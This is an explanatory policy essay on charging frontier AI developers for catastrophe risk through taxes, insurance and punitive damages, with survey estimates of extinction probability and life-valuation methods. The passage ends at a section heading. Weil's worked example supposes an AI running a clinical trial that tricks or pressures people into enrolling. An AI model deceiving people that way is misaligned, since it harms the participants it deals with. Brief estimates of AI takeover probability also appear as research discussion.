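# When a charge for AI catastrophe risk exceeds developers' revenues and acts as a ban

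## What a risk charge is and how it could close an industry

A risk charge is a payment that a company must make in advance for harm it might cause. A government can levy it as a tax or fee, or require companies to buy insurance, in which case the charge is the premium. Some lawyers, economists and writers on AI safety want such a charge for frontier AI developers, companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They fear that these systems could one day cause a disaster too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, including human extinction. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the chief executives of all three companies have themselves signed a statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

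A charge that reflects the risk of catastrophe grows with the value of what humanity could lose, which in the case of extinction is everything. Even a small probability of extinction may therefore produce a charge larger than all the developers' revenues. If a government demanded that much, AI development would remain legal, but no developer could afford to continue, so the charge would be a de facto ban.

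### Harm to others and its price

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Weil explains what economists call an external harm, or externality, using the example of someone deciding whether to drive to work. She usually gives proper weight to the money, the time and the exercise she would get from walking, because these all affect her. The exhaust mostly affects other people, so she has little reason to count it. She will sometimes drive even when the trip is worth less to her than the damage it does to them.

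In 1920, the English economist Arthur Pigou proposed what is now the standard remedy, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. Suppose driving is worth $4 more to a commuter than taking the bus, and the exhaust does $1 of damage. With a $1 tax she still drives, and she should, since the trip does more good than harm. If the damage is $6, the $6 tax exceeds her $4 benefit, so she takes the bus. The tax stops her from driving even though driving is still legal and the tax is no higher than it should be.

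Catastrophes from AI differ from exhaust in that they may never occur, so the tax has to fall on the risk. Economists multiply the probability of a harm by its size in money and call the result the expected loss. One chance in a thousand of doing $1 million of damage is an expected loss of $1,000. A Pigouvian charge on a risky activity equals the expected loss to other people:

charge = probability of the harm × size of the loss

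For an annual charge, the probability is the annual hazard, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens that year, given that it has not happened before.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that frontier AI is a textbook case of an external harm, because developers generate catastrophic risks that they do not bear. His example on the podcast is a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. For the company, the bet is worth about $50 billion. Its managers would die too, but they do not count the deaths of eight billion other people as a cost to the firm. Weil calls the same bet a losing one for the world. If the company's profit is the only benefit, that is true when the world is worth more than $50 quadrillion, a million times $50 billion, so even in this simple example the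 conclusion depends on the value placed on the loss.

### Why a lawsuit cannot do the job

The law needs no advance charge for most accidents. A driver who runs over a pedestrian pays damages, and the prospect of paying gives every driver a reason to take care. This is tort law, under which private parties sue each other over wrongs other than breaches of contract. It is convenient because a court can measure the harm after it happens.

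After an extinction there would be no plaintiff, court or defendant. Weil puts extinction in a wider class of harms that he calls practically non-compensable. This class also includes disasters that would leave survivors but no working legal system, and disasters that would bankrupt the company even if the courts survived. On the podcast he estimates that the largest insurance policies pay out about $10 billion. His host, Daniel Filan, calculates that such a policy would cover about a thousand deaths, since US agencies count roughly $10 million for each death. A disaster that killed a million people would exhaust the policy and then the company's assets.

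An injurer that lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full is usually called judgment-proof (Cristian Trout, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025). Once the damage exceeds its assets, further damage costs it nothing. A developer with $50 billion in assets loses $50 billion whether its system does $50 billion of harm or $50 trillion. If the larger disaster has a probability of one in a thousand, the expected loss is $50 billion to the world but $50 million to the developer. The threat of a lawsuit then gives the developer an incentive to take care that is a thousand times too weak.

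It is disputed how much developers' limited assets matter for smaller catastrophes, and Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, has changed his mind about it. He asked which developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, his ceiling for what commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could, but several start-ups probably could not. He concluded that the race for market share, the underfunding of safety research and the overconfidence of founders distort developers' choices more than their limited assets do. But a $20 billion disaster is small compared with the ones at issue here. No company could pay the damages for extinction, and Trout treats existential risks as commercially uninsurable.

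Filan raises a harder objection, which is that developers may not believe in the risk. Many people who worry about extinction from AI put the probability far above one in a million, and a developer who agreed with them would hold back for its own sake. If developers do not believe in the risk, they will not expect a lawsuit, and the prospect of one will not deter them. Weil concedes the point for liability alone and answers it with compulsory insurance, since a developer would have to convince an insurer before proceeding. Supporters of an advance fee can give the same reply, because a developer pays the fee whatever it believes, as long as somebody else estimates the probability.

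### Trout's fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the state should charge developers before a dangerous system exists. Under his AI Disaster Insurance Program, the government would cover developers' liability for certain disasters, and developers would pay a fee for every training run. Participation would be compulsory for anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of effective compute, which is the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms.

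The fee is based on an estimated value and probability for each disaster scenario. A government agency, perhaps the Department of Homeland Security, estimates the value. Independent experts and the developers themselves estimate the probability in a regular survey, held yearly for example. In Trout's sample question, respondents estimate how likely disaster D is within a time t, for an AI trained on compute x.

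Developers know most about their own systems and have most to gain from playing down the danger. Trout would therefore pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. The highest payments go to answers that turn out more common than the respondents predicted. A respondent who expects enough of the others to be honest earns most by being honest too. A developer might still gain more from a lower fee than from the payment, so Trout suggests either making the payment much larger or leaving out a developer's estimate when the agency works out that developer's own fee. He notes that, under the second option, a developer could raise its competitors' fees by giving high estimates.

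The method rewards respondents for answering sincerely, but sincere answers can still be wrong. Experts improve at ordinary forecasting by learning how accurate their past forecasts were. They can't learn this way from a forecast of extinction that came true, because no one would be left to check it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more empirical tests, but testing it on other questions would show little about how well it works for extinction.

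Another weakness of the fee is that it may not reward precautions. Trout criticises the indemnity fees of American nuclear plants, which were the maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee only by designing a smaller plant. He wants AI developers to be able to lower theirs by reducing risk, and he mentions "individualized" fees. Yet he makes the fee a function of effective compute, and his sample survey question includes no other information about the system. Unless the survey also covers safety measures, a developer can lower its fee only by training a smaller system.

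Weil, who once campaigned for a carbon tax, has a related reason for doubting that a tax suits AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a government can tax each ton. But two AI systems of equal size can differ greatly in danger, and a tax on size would fall equally on careful and careless developers. He adds that if regulators could measure a system's danger before its release, they could simply decide whether to allow it.

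### Weil's damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, to "pull forward" the liability that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. Courts would award them when an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, in a way that suggests the harm could easily have been far worse.

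In his worked example, an AI system running a clinical trial is short of volunteers and tricks or pressures people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss is $2 billion, so the hundred plaintiffs receive that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million each.

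That sum matches the risk only if an accident small enough for the developer to pay for was certain to happen and reach a court. If the developer thought the chance of this was one in ten, it would have expected to pay $200 million for imposing an expected loss of $2 billion, and the award would need to be ten times larger to correct this. The amount of risk that punitive damages can cover therefore depends on how often near misses, or "warning shots", happen before a catastrophe. Weil estimates that with a thousand warning shots for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to a thousand times the largest insurable sum, but with ten they can cover only ten times that sum. If the most that anyone can insure is $10 billion, the two limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the cost of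 the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at roughly $16 trillion, which is more than either limit. Weil's original paper assumed that insurers might cover up to $1 trillion, which would multiply both limits by a hundred. He accepts that if warning shots prove rare, governments may have to fall back on approving systems one by one, as they do with medicines.

American law is also an obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation; in the clinical trial the multiple is 200. Trout also objects that judges and juries would estimate the catastrophic risk ad hoc, and that a developer might decide its money is better spent on good lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk requires an estimate of its size, and that a jury can at least see how the system failed. Weil's case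 is stronger when small failures happen early. If a disaster came without warning, only Trout's fee would have raised any money, because it can be charged before anything fails.

Weil would also require liability insurance, with the amount rising as a system's capabilities become more dangerous. Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk he gave in February 2026, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), still lists this requirement as part of his framework, along with punitive damages and liability without proof of fault.

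### A price nobody can pay

Neither payment would compensate the victims of an extinction. The plaintiffs in Weil's example would each collect $20 million for a catastrophe that did not happen, and Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research. The state could not honour its indemnity either, since Trout observes that governments are also judgment-proof against such risks. Trout writes that for existential risks the premium stops serving as insurance and becomes in effect a Pigouvian tax. An ordinary insurance fund has to hold enough to pay its claims. Here there will be no claims and the money can only deter, so the only test of the amount is what it leads developers to do.

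The charge may lead developers to stop. Weil writes that a developer cannot deploy its system if it can neither find a policy it can afford nor persuade investors to put up the capital instead. Trout's indemnity proposal contains no provision for a developer that cannot pay its fee. In his 2026 article, Trout argues that premiums rise with the scale of a developer's activity, so even crude premiums would discourage excess and give the whole industry a stronger reason to show that its technology is safe enough to continue. He also expects cover for AI catastrophes to be scarce or unaffordable because insurers lack appetite for the risk. He proposes a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own jointly. A mutual can make up for missing insurers and may help its members reduce the risk, but joint ownership does not lower the price of the risk that remains.

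The government could cover losses beyond what the mutual can pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sketches such a backstop, possibly on the condition that developers contribute premiums, and leaves the full design to a later paper. On a MATS page for prospective research fellows (*Cristian Trout*), Trout warns that a badly designed federal backstop "will simply be a subsidy for AI companies". By that reasoning, a government that cuts the fee until developers can afford it is subsidizing them by the difference.

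When one reckless developer cannot afford its charge, the others carry on, and the policy has worked as Pigou's tax does on the driver. It is less clear what the state has done when the correct charge is more than the whole industry earns and no developer can afford it.

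## Surveys and forecasts of the annual probability

The size of the charge depends first on the annual probability of extinction from AI, which nobody can measure. Insurers can price car accidents by counting past ones, but the only estimates for extinction come from asking people, mainly AI researchers, forecasters with good track records and employees of AI laboratories. Converted to yearly figures, their answers differ by a factor of several thousand, partly because they disagree about the danger and partly because they answered questions about different events and periods.

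### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds among people who publish at leading AI venues, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The results of the December 2024 round came out in September 2026.

In the 2016 round, respondents were asked about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave 5 per cent to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the two latest rounds, the main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per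 cent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent in the 2024 round. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

Expected loss is proportional to probability, so a government that trusts every respondent equally should base the charge on the mean estimate rather than the median. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, and in 2023 using it instead of the median would have tripled the charge.

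The main question also has no deadline, so a respondent who says 10 per cent may be thinking of the next twenty years or the next thousand. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes other versions, including one limited to the next 100 years and one about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control AI. In 2023 the median answer to the version about control was 10 per cent, twice that of the main question, although loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. The respondents were different people, but if they had thought their probabilities through, the narrower outcome should not have received the higher one. Wording had an even larger effect elsewhere in the same survey series. In the 2024 round, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, but to be able to automate every occupation only by 2098.

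The sample also has weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about 10 per cent. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It put an adapted version of the question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, and their mean answer before the event began was 50.5 per cent.

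Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the main question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, whereas nine in ten of the researchers surveyed in 2023 answered between 0 and 70 per cent. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. Their answers are therefore not an independent check on those surveys.

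### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI risk, and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of forecasting ordinary political and economic events. Unlike AI Impacts, the tournament specified a date and a narrow event. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent and the median AI expert 3 per cent.

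The superforecasters and AI experts spent months exchanging arguments, and the organisers paid for persuasive ones, but the two groups' estimates barely converged. The disagreement therefore persisted even though each side had heard the other's arguments. The superforecasters have the better forecasting record, built on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Although the AI experts know more about the technology, many of them chose the field because they were worried about it.

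### Estimates from inside the laboratories

The heads of the laboratories have mostly avoided giving a percentage for the risk of extinction. The statement on extinction risk that three of them signed in 2023 contains no probability. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover far more than extinction.

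Their employees have been more specific, especially since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, with no time frame. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent, also with no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated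 slowdown.

These people are not a random sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed Nanda and Irving for a series whose subjects it found through its own contacts, and that it acknowledges safety staff are overrepresented. Coxon suspects a bias in the other direction. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he writes that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible.

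### Extinction and wider catastrophes

If the government sets a charge by multiplying a probability by a loss, both must refer to the same event. AI could take control from people without killing them, or kill a billion people without ending the species. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but this was not a forecast of extinction. The AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 10 per cent belongs to each.

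AI may be much more likely to gain control of the resources that people now hold than to cause human extinction. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff estimated both probabilities from past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, such as inventions that once seemed threatening and the spread of humans among other large animals. Depending on how he combined these events, the average probability of extinction by 2070 was between 0.03 and 4 per cent. The averages for AI gaining control were 16 to 26 per cent.

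More recent surveys have mostly asked about events smaller than extinction. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions. If AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, the probability is 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the probabilities by the same dates are 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

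*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set a much lower threshold for catastrophe, for example a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to reach that threshold within five years. A government that multiplied that 10 per cent by the value of all human life would be charging for human extinction, which the experts had not forecast.

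### From a cumulative probability to an annual hazard

Most of these estimates cover several years, but an annual charge needs the annual hazard. Suppose the hazard is the same each year and call it h. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h, and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T. If P is the probability of the catastrophe at some point in those T years, the chance of avoiding it is also 1 − P. Setting the two equal and solving for h gives

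h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For the superforecasters, P is 0.0038 and T is the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, so the hazard is about 0.005 per cent a year, or one in 20,000. The median probability in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10 per cent, but the respondents gave no period. If we assume 20 years, the hazard is about 0.5 per cent a year, or one in 200. If we assume 100 years, it is 0.1 per cent a year, so the choice between these periods changes the charge fivefold.

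| Estimate | Event | Years | Probability over the period | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 77 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| Tournament AI experts | Extinction | 77 | 3% | 0.04% |
| AI Impacts median, long period | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 (assumed) | 10% | 0.1% |
| AI Impacts median, short period | Extinction or disempowerment | 20 (assumed) | 10% | 0.5% |
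| Hubinger | Extinction | 10 | Over 10% | Over 1% |
| Williams | Extinction, without regulation or a slowdown | 3 | 70% | 33% |

Dividing P by T gives almost the same answer when P is small. But for Williams's estimate it would give 23 per cent a year instead of 33, because the hazard in the second and third years applies only if humanity has survived until then.

### Danger that is not spread evenly

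The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. This is reasonable for asteroids, whose rate of arrival hardly changes within a century. But Freitas-Groff distinguishes such annual risks from the risk of a single event, like the creation of a new technology, and many accounts of AI catastrophe fit the second type better. In these accounts, the danger comes when developers first build systems that can outwit them, and people who survive that period may be fairly safe.

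Suppose the 10 per cent risk over 20 years falls entirely within two of those years. The hazard is then about 5 per cent in each of the two years and zero in the other eighteen. A charge based on the average of 0.5 per cent would be ten times too low in the dangerous years. Developers would also pay it in the other eighteen, when it might close the industry even though its products were harmless. A government that knew which years were dangerous could adjust the charge, but the researchers disagree by decades about when such systems will arrive.

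The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave answers for three dates. In the rapid scenario, their medians imply a hazard of about 0.2 per cent a year up to 2050 and about 0.1 per cent a year from then until 2100. These figures are rough, since medians for different dates need not come from the same person, and they cover mass death, not extinction. Still, these experts do not seem to expect one short period of extreme danger. Williams does expect one, so an average over the century would be useless to someone with his view.

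Trout's fee partly avoids this problem because developers would owe it for each training run, which is the dangerous activity. But the government would need a probability for each particular run, and none of the surveys included a question about that.

### From the industry to a single model

The AI Impacts question covers "future AI advances" by anyone, so a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year on that basis includes the risk from all the American laboratories, their Chinese competitors and companies that do not exist yet. If a government charged each developer for the whole 0.5 per cent, it would collect the expected loss several times over. To avoid this, it would have to estimate how much risk each developer adds, which is harder than dividing the total by the number of developers.

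The figures also depend on what respondents expect governments to do. Williams explicitly made his 70 per cent conditional on no regulation and no slowdown. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave low answers because they expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before 10 per cent of humanity died. If a government sets a weak charge because of a low estimate from people who expect strict regulation, it removes the reason the estimate was low.

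Developers assess individual models in system cards, reports on a model's abilities and safety that usually accompany its release. System cards from 2026 use words such as "low" or "very low" to rate the risk from misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A regulator cannot calculate a charge from these words. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and the charge would be a thousand times smaller in the second case. A developer charged according to its own rating would also have a strong reason to choose the smaller number.

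### Whether such numbers can support a policy

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this use of probabilities. Insurers can estimate risks from many past cases, they argue, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as too weak a basis for restricting what people may do, because others can reasonably reject it.

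A good forecasting record is little evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities accurately. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is zero if the event does not happen. In that case, a forecaster who said 1 per cent loses 0.0001 points, and one who said 0.01 per cent loses practically nothing. Both scores are excellent, and it would take hundreds of similar questions to tell the forecasters apart, even though a charge based on the first forecast would be a hundred times as large as one based on the second.

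Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims must be open to disproof. A forecast of extinction largely fails this test. If humanity is still here in ten years, that won't disprove Hubinger's estimate, which left up to a 90 per cent chance of survival.

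Grace has defended the surveys but concedes much of this. In the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, she said of the 2023 results that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is more informative than the exact percentage. That belief may be enough to justify safety research or inspections, which make sense whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10 per cent, but setting a charge requires a more exact figure, because the charge would be ten times larger at 10 per cent.

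Supporters of a charge can reply that a government has to choose a number, even if that number is zero. A charge of zero would be correct only if the risk to others were zero, and no survey or forecasting tournament supports that estimate. People also commonly act on judgements about events that happen once. Investors mark down a company's shares when they think bankruptcy is more likely, even though they cannot watch the same company go bankrupt repeatedly to measure how often it happens.

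Investors who misjudge bankruptcies lose money, so over time the better judges gain influence over prices. Forecasts of human extinction lack this correction because nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will end, which weakens the comparison with investors. The point about zero is stronger, but it applies only to governments that would otherwise use a charge. Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently leave out the charge and favour measures that are worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities, without believing that the risk is zero.

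Even a very uncertain estimate of the annual probability can be enough for a decision if every plausible value leads to the same result. If the charge exceeded developers' revenues at the superforecasters' 0.005 per cent a year, it would also exceed them at 0.5 per cent, so the industry would close despite the hundredfold disagreement.

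## Valuing the loss: deaths, output and future people

The charge also depends on the size of the loss, so a government has to express the end of humanity in dollars. The usual method multiplies the value that American agencies place on preventing one death by the number of people alive. At $10 million a life, this gives $82 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). Other methods give totals as low as $0.5 quadrillion, so the choice of method can change the charge more than a hundredfold.

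### The value of a statistical life

Agencies value deaths using the value of a statistical life, which comes from the amounts people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, not from what they would take in exchange for their lives. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, even if none of them could pay that much to save their own life.

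American agencies rely mainly on wages. Suppose two jobs require the same skills and hours, but one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays $1,000 more. Ten thousand workers in the dangerous job earn an extra $10 million between them, and on average one more of them dies:

$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

Real jobs also differ in comfort, prestige and bargaining power, and researchers have to separate the effects of these from the effect of danger. If workers underestimate the danger, they will accept too little extra pay and the estimate will be too low. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* mentions other sources of estimates, such as purchases of bike helmets and smoke alarms, and surveys, which European agencies tend to prefer.

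The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services a value of $14.1 million for deaths in 2026, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which the agency adjusts for inflation and income. According to the research institute Resources for the Future, the EPA has not updated that figure with new research since 1997.

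These values are also political. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) puts the EPA's adjusted figure at about $11.7 million and criticizes the agency for no longer counting the benefits of lives saved when it evaluates air pollution rules. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues that the decision breaks with the agency's own guidelines. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance, partly because the guidance appeared to inflate benefits in support of regulations. An administration that disliked a charge on AI could likewise reduce it by lowering the value of a life, without disputing any forecast of extinction.

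### From one life to everyone

Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, on a website about deterring people from risking human extinction, applies a round $10 million to everyone alive:

$10 million × 8.2 billion people = $82 quadrillion

At Kearsley's $14.1 million per life, the total is $116 quadrillion. Even at the lower total of $82 quadrillion, the one-in-a-million risk in Weil's $50 billion bet amounts to an expected loss of $82 billion, so the world would lose on the bet.

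Both totals are calculated as if everyone would pay as much for safety as Americans do, but most people are far poorer. Kearsley assumes that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income as American earnings grow. If the same proportion holds between countries, the value for people with a tenth of American income is $1 million instead of $10 million. World output per person is about 16 per cent of the American figure at market exchange rates, so the average value would be $1.6 million and the total about $13 quadrillion. The expected loss from Weil's bet would then be only $13 billion, and the world would gain from the bet. OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* more directly derives separate values for high-income countries, for low- and middle-income countries and for the world.

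The value is lower for a poor woman because she needs her money more and so gives up less of it for safety, not because she cares less about her life. If she has to pay for a safety measure herself, it makes sense to use her own valuation, since a higher one could force her to buy safety instead of food. But AI developers would pay this charge, and most of them are in rich countries, which weakens the case for the adjustment. Some case remains, because poor people would also lose whatever benefits AI would have brought them.

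An American agency could count only American deaths, as Shulman and Thornley do in their main calculation. Valuing 330 million lives at $10 million each gives a total of $3.3 quadrillion. They also see a case for counting foreigners, and note that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the harm from carbon dioxide.

Someone who distrusts values of life can instead add up what the economy would have produced. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, which makes a dollar next year worth about 95 cents today, a steady income that lasts for ever is worth 20 times one year's amount, or roughly $2 quadrillion here. If output grew by 3 per cent a year, the multiple would be 1 ÷ (0.05 − 0.03), or 50, and the total $5.5 quadrillion. Existing assets alone, if they are worth about five times a year's output, come to about $0.5 quadrillion. These methods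 understate the loss because they leave out most of what people value in being alive. They would count the death of a pensioner who produces nothing as no loss, although she would pay to avoid it.

### Posner's low price for extinction

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge who wrote widely on law and economics, chose a very low value in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). As Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, explains in a review, Posner normally used $2 million a life in his calculations, but he cut this to $50,000 for risks below one in a million. He also doubled the six billion people then alive to allow for future lives:

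$50,000 × 12 billion = $600 trillion

Posner used this figure to assess a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory that collides heavy atomic nuclei. Some people feared that a collision would create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert the matter around it until the Earth had shrunk to a sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this almost impossible. Posner assumed a probability of one in ten million a year, which makes the expected loss $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting. He initially put the accelerator's benefits at $250 million a year, and over the same period these exceeded its costs by $400 million. Subtracting the expected loss left a net loss of $100 million, so on these figures a charge equal to the expected loss would have made the accelerator not worth building.

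He reached this result with a figure less than a hundredth of the $82 quadrillion that a modern value of life implies. At $82 quadrillion, the expected loss would have been $8.2 billion a year. CERN, the European laboratory, gave one in 500 million a year as an upper limit on the probability, not a best estimate. At that limit, the expected loss over ten years would still have been $1.4 billion, well above the $400 million surplus. The lowest of Brookhaven's own upper limits was one in 500 billion, at which the surplus easily exceeds the expected loss. Parson concludes that the numbers are too easy to change for such a calculation to settle the decision.

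He also finds Posner's reasons for the low value unpersuasive. Posner argued that studies of people's choices do not cover such small risks, and that people tend to ignore them. Parson replies that the studies could hardly cover them, because at $5 million a life a one-in-a-million risk is worth only $5, and that people often overestimate small risks that are unfamiliar or dreaded. The cut also had the odd result that Posner priced an asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, five times his price for human extinction, because the strike was likely enough for him to use the ordinary $2 million a life.

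AI developers could not use Posner's rule to obtain a low charge. Even the tournament superforecasters' estimate of the annual risk, one in 20,000, is fifty times his threshold of one in a million, so his ordinary value of $2 million per life would apply. Posner doubled the population in his calculation, and doing the same with today's population gives a total of $33 quadrillion.

| Method | Assumptions | Total |
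|---|---|---|
| Kearsley's value for everyone | $14.1 million × 8.2 billion people | $116 quadrillion |
| Extinction Bounties | $10 million × 8.2 billion people | $82 quadrillion |
| Posner's ordinary value, updated | $2 million × 16.4 billion present and future people | $33 quadrillion |
| Value adjusted to incomes | $1.6 million on average × 8.2 billion people | $13 quadrillion |
| Growing output | 50 × $110 trillion | $5.5 quadrillion |
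| American deaths only | $10 million × 330 million people | $3.3 quadrillion |
| Steady output | 20 × $110 trillion | About $2 quadrillion |
| Posner's reduced value | $50,000 × 12 billion present and future people | $0.6 quadrillion |
| Existing assets | 5 × $110 trillion | About $0.5 quadrillion |

### Small risks and the death of everyone

Humanity could never pay $82 quadrillion, about 750 years of world output, but this does not refute the method, because the value of a statistical life is a rate for small risks. It represents money that people would actually pay only after it is multiplied by a small probability. The 100,000 people in the EPA's example would together pay $10 million to prevent one death. At that rate their lives are worth $1 trillion in all, but nobody would infer that they have that much money.

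Only some estimates of the risk from AI are small enough to value at $10 million a life. The superforecasters' estimate of one in 20,000 a year is comparable to ordinary risks at work, and at that rate it comes to $500 a year for each person, which most Americans could afford. A risk of 0.5 per cent a year comes to $50,000, nearly four times what the average person in the world produces annually. The EPA's regulations typically change people's risks by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, so there is little reason to trust the $10 million figure at 0.5 per cent. As the risk grows, the figure overstates what people would pay to reduce it, because they run out of money.

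A government could instead ask how much people would demand to accept the risk, which seems fairer when developers impose it without their consent. That amount has no upper limit. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would be very unlikely to accept $10 million for certain death, because she could not spend the money. By this measure, $10 million per life is too low for large risks.

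The estimates also come from deaths that leave almost everyone else alive. A mother pays for her own safety partly to spare her children grief and hardship. Extinction would leave no bereaved children, which is a reason to lower the value, but it would also kill her children, and most parents would much rather their children grieve than die. The EPA notes that in many studies people pay more when a measure protects others as well as themselves. People also pay more to avoid cancer than other causes of death, perhaps partly because they dread it, and Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same holds for nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. On balance, everyone dying at once probably raises the value.

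### People who would never be born

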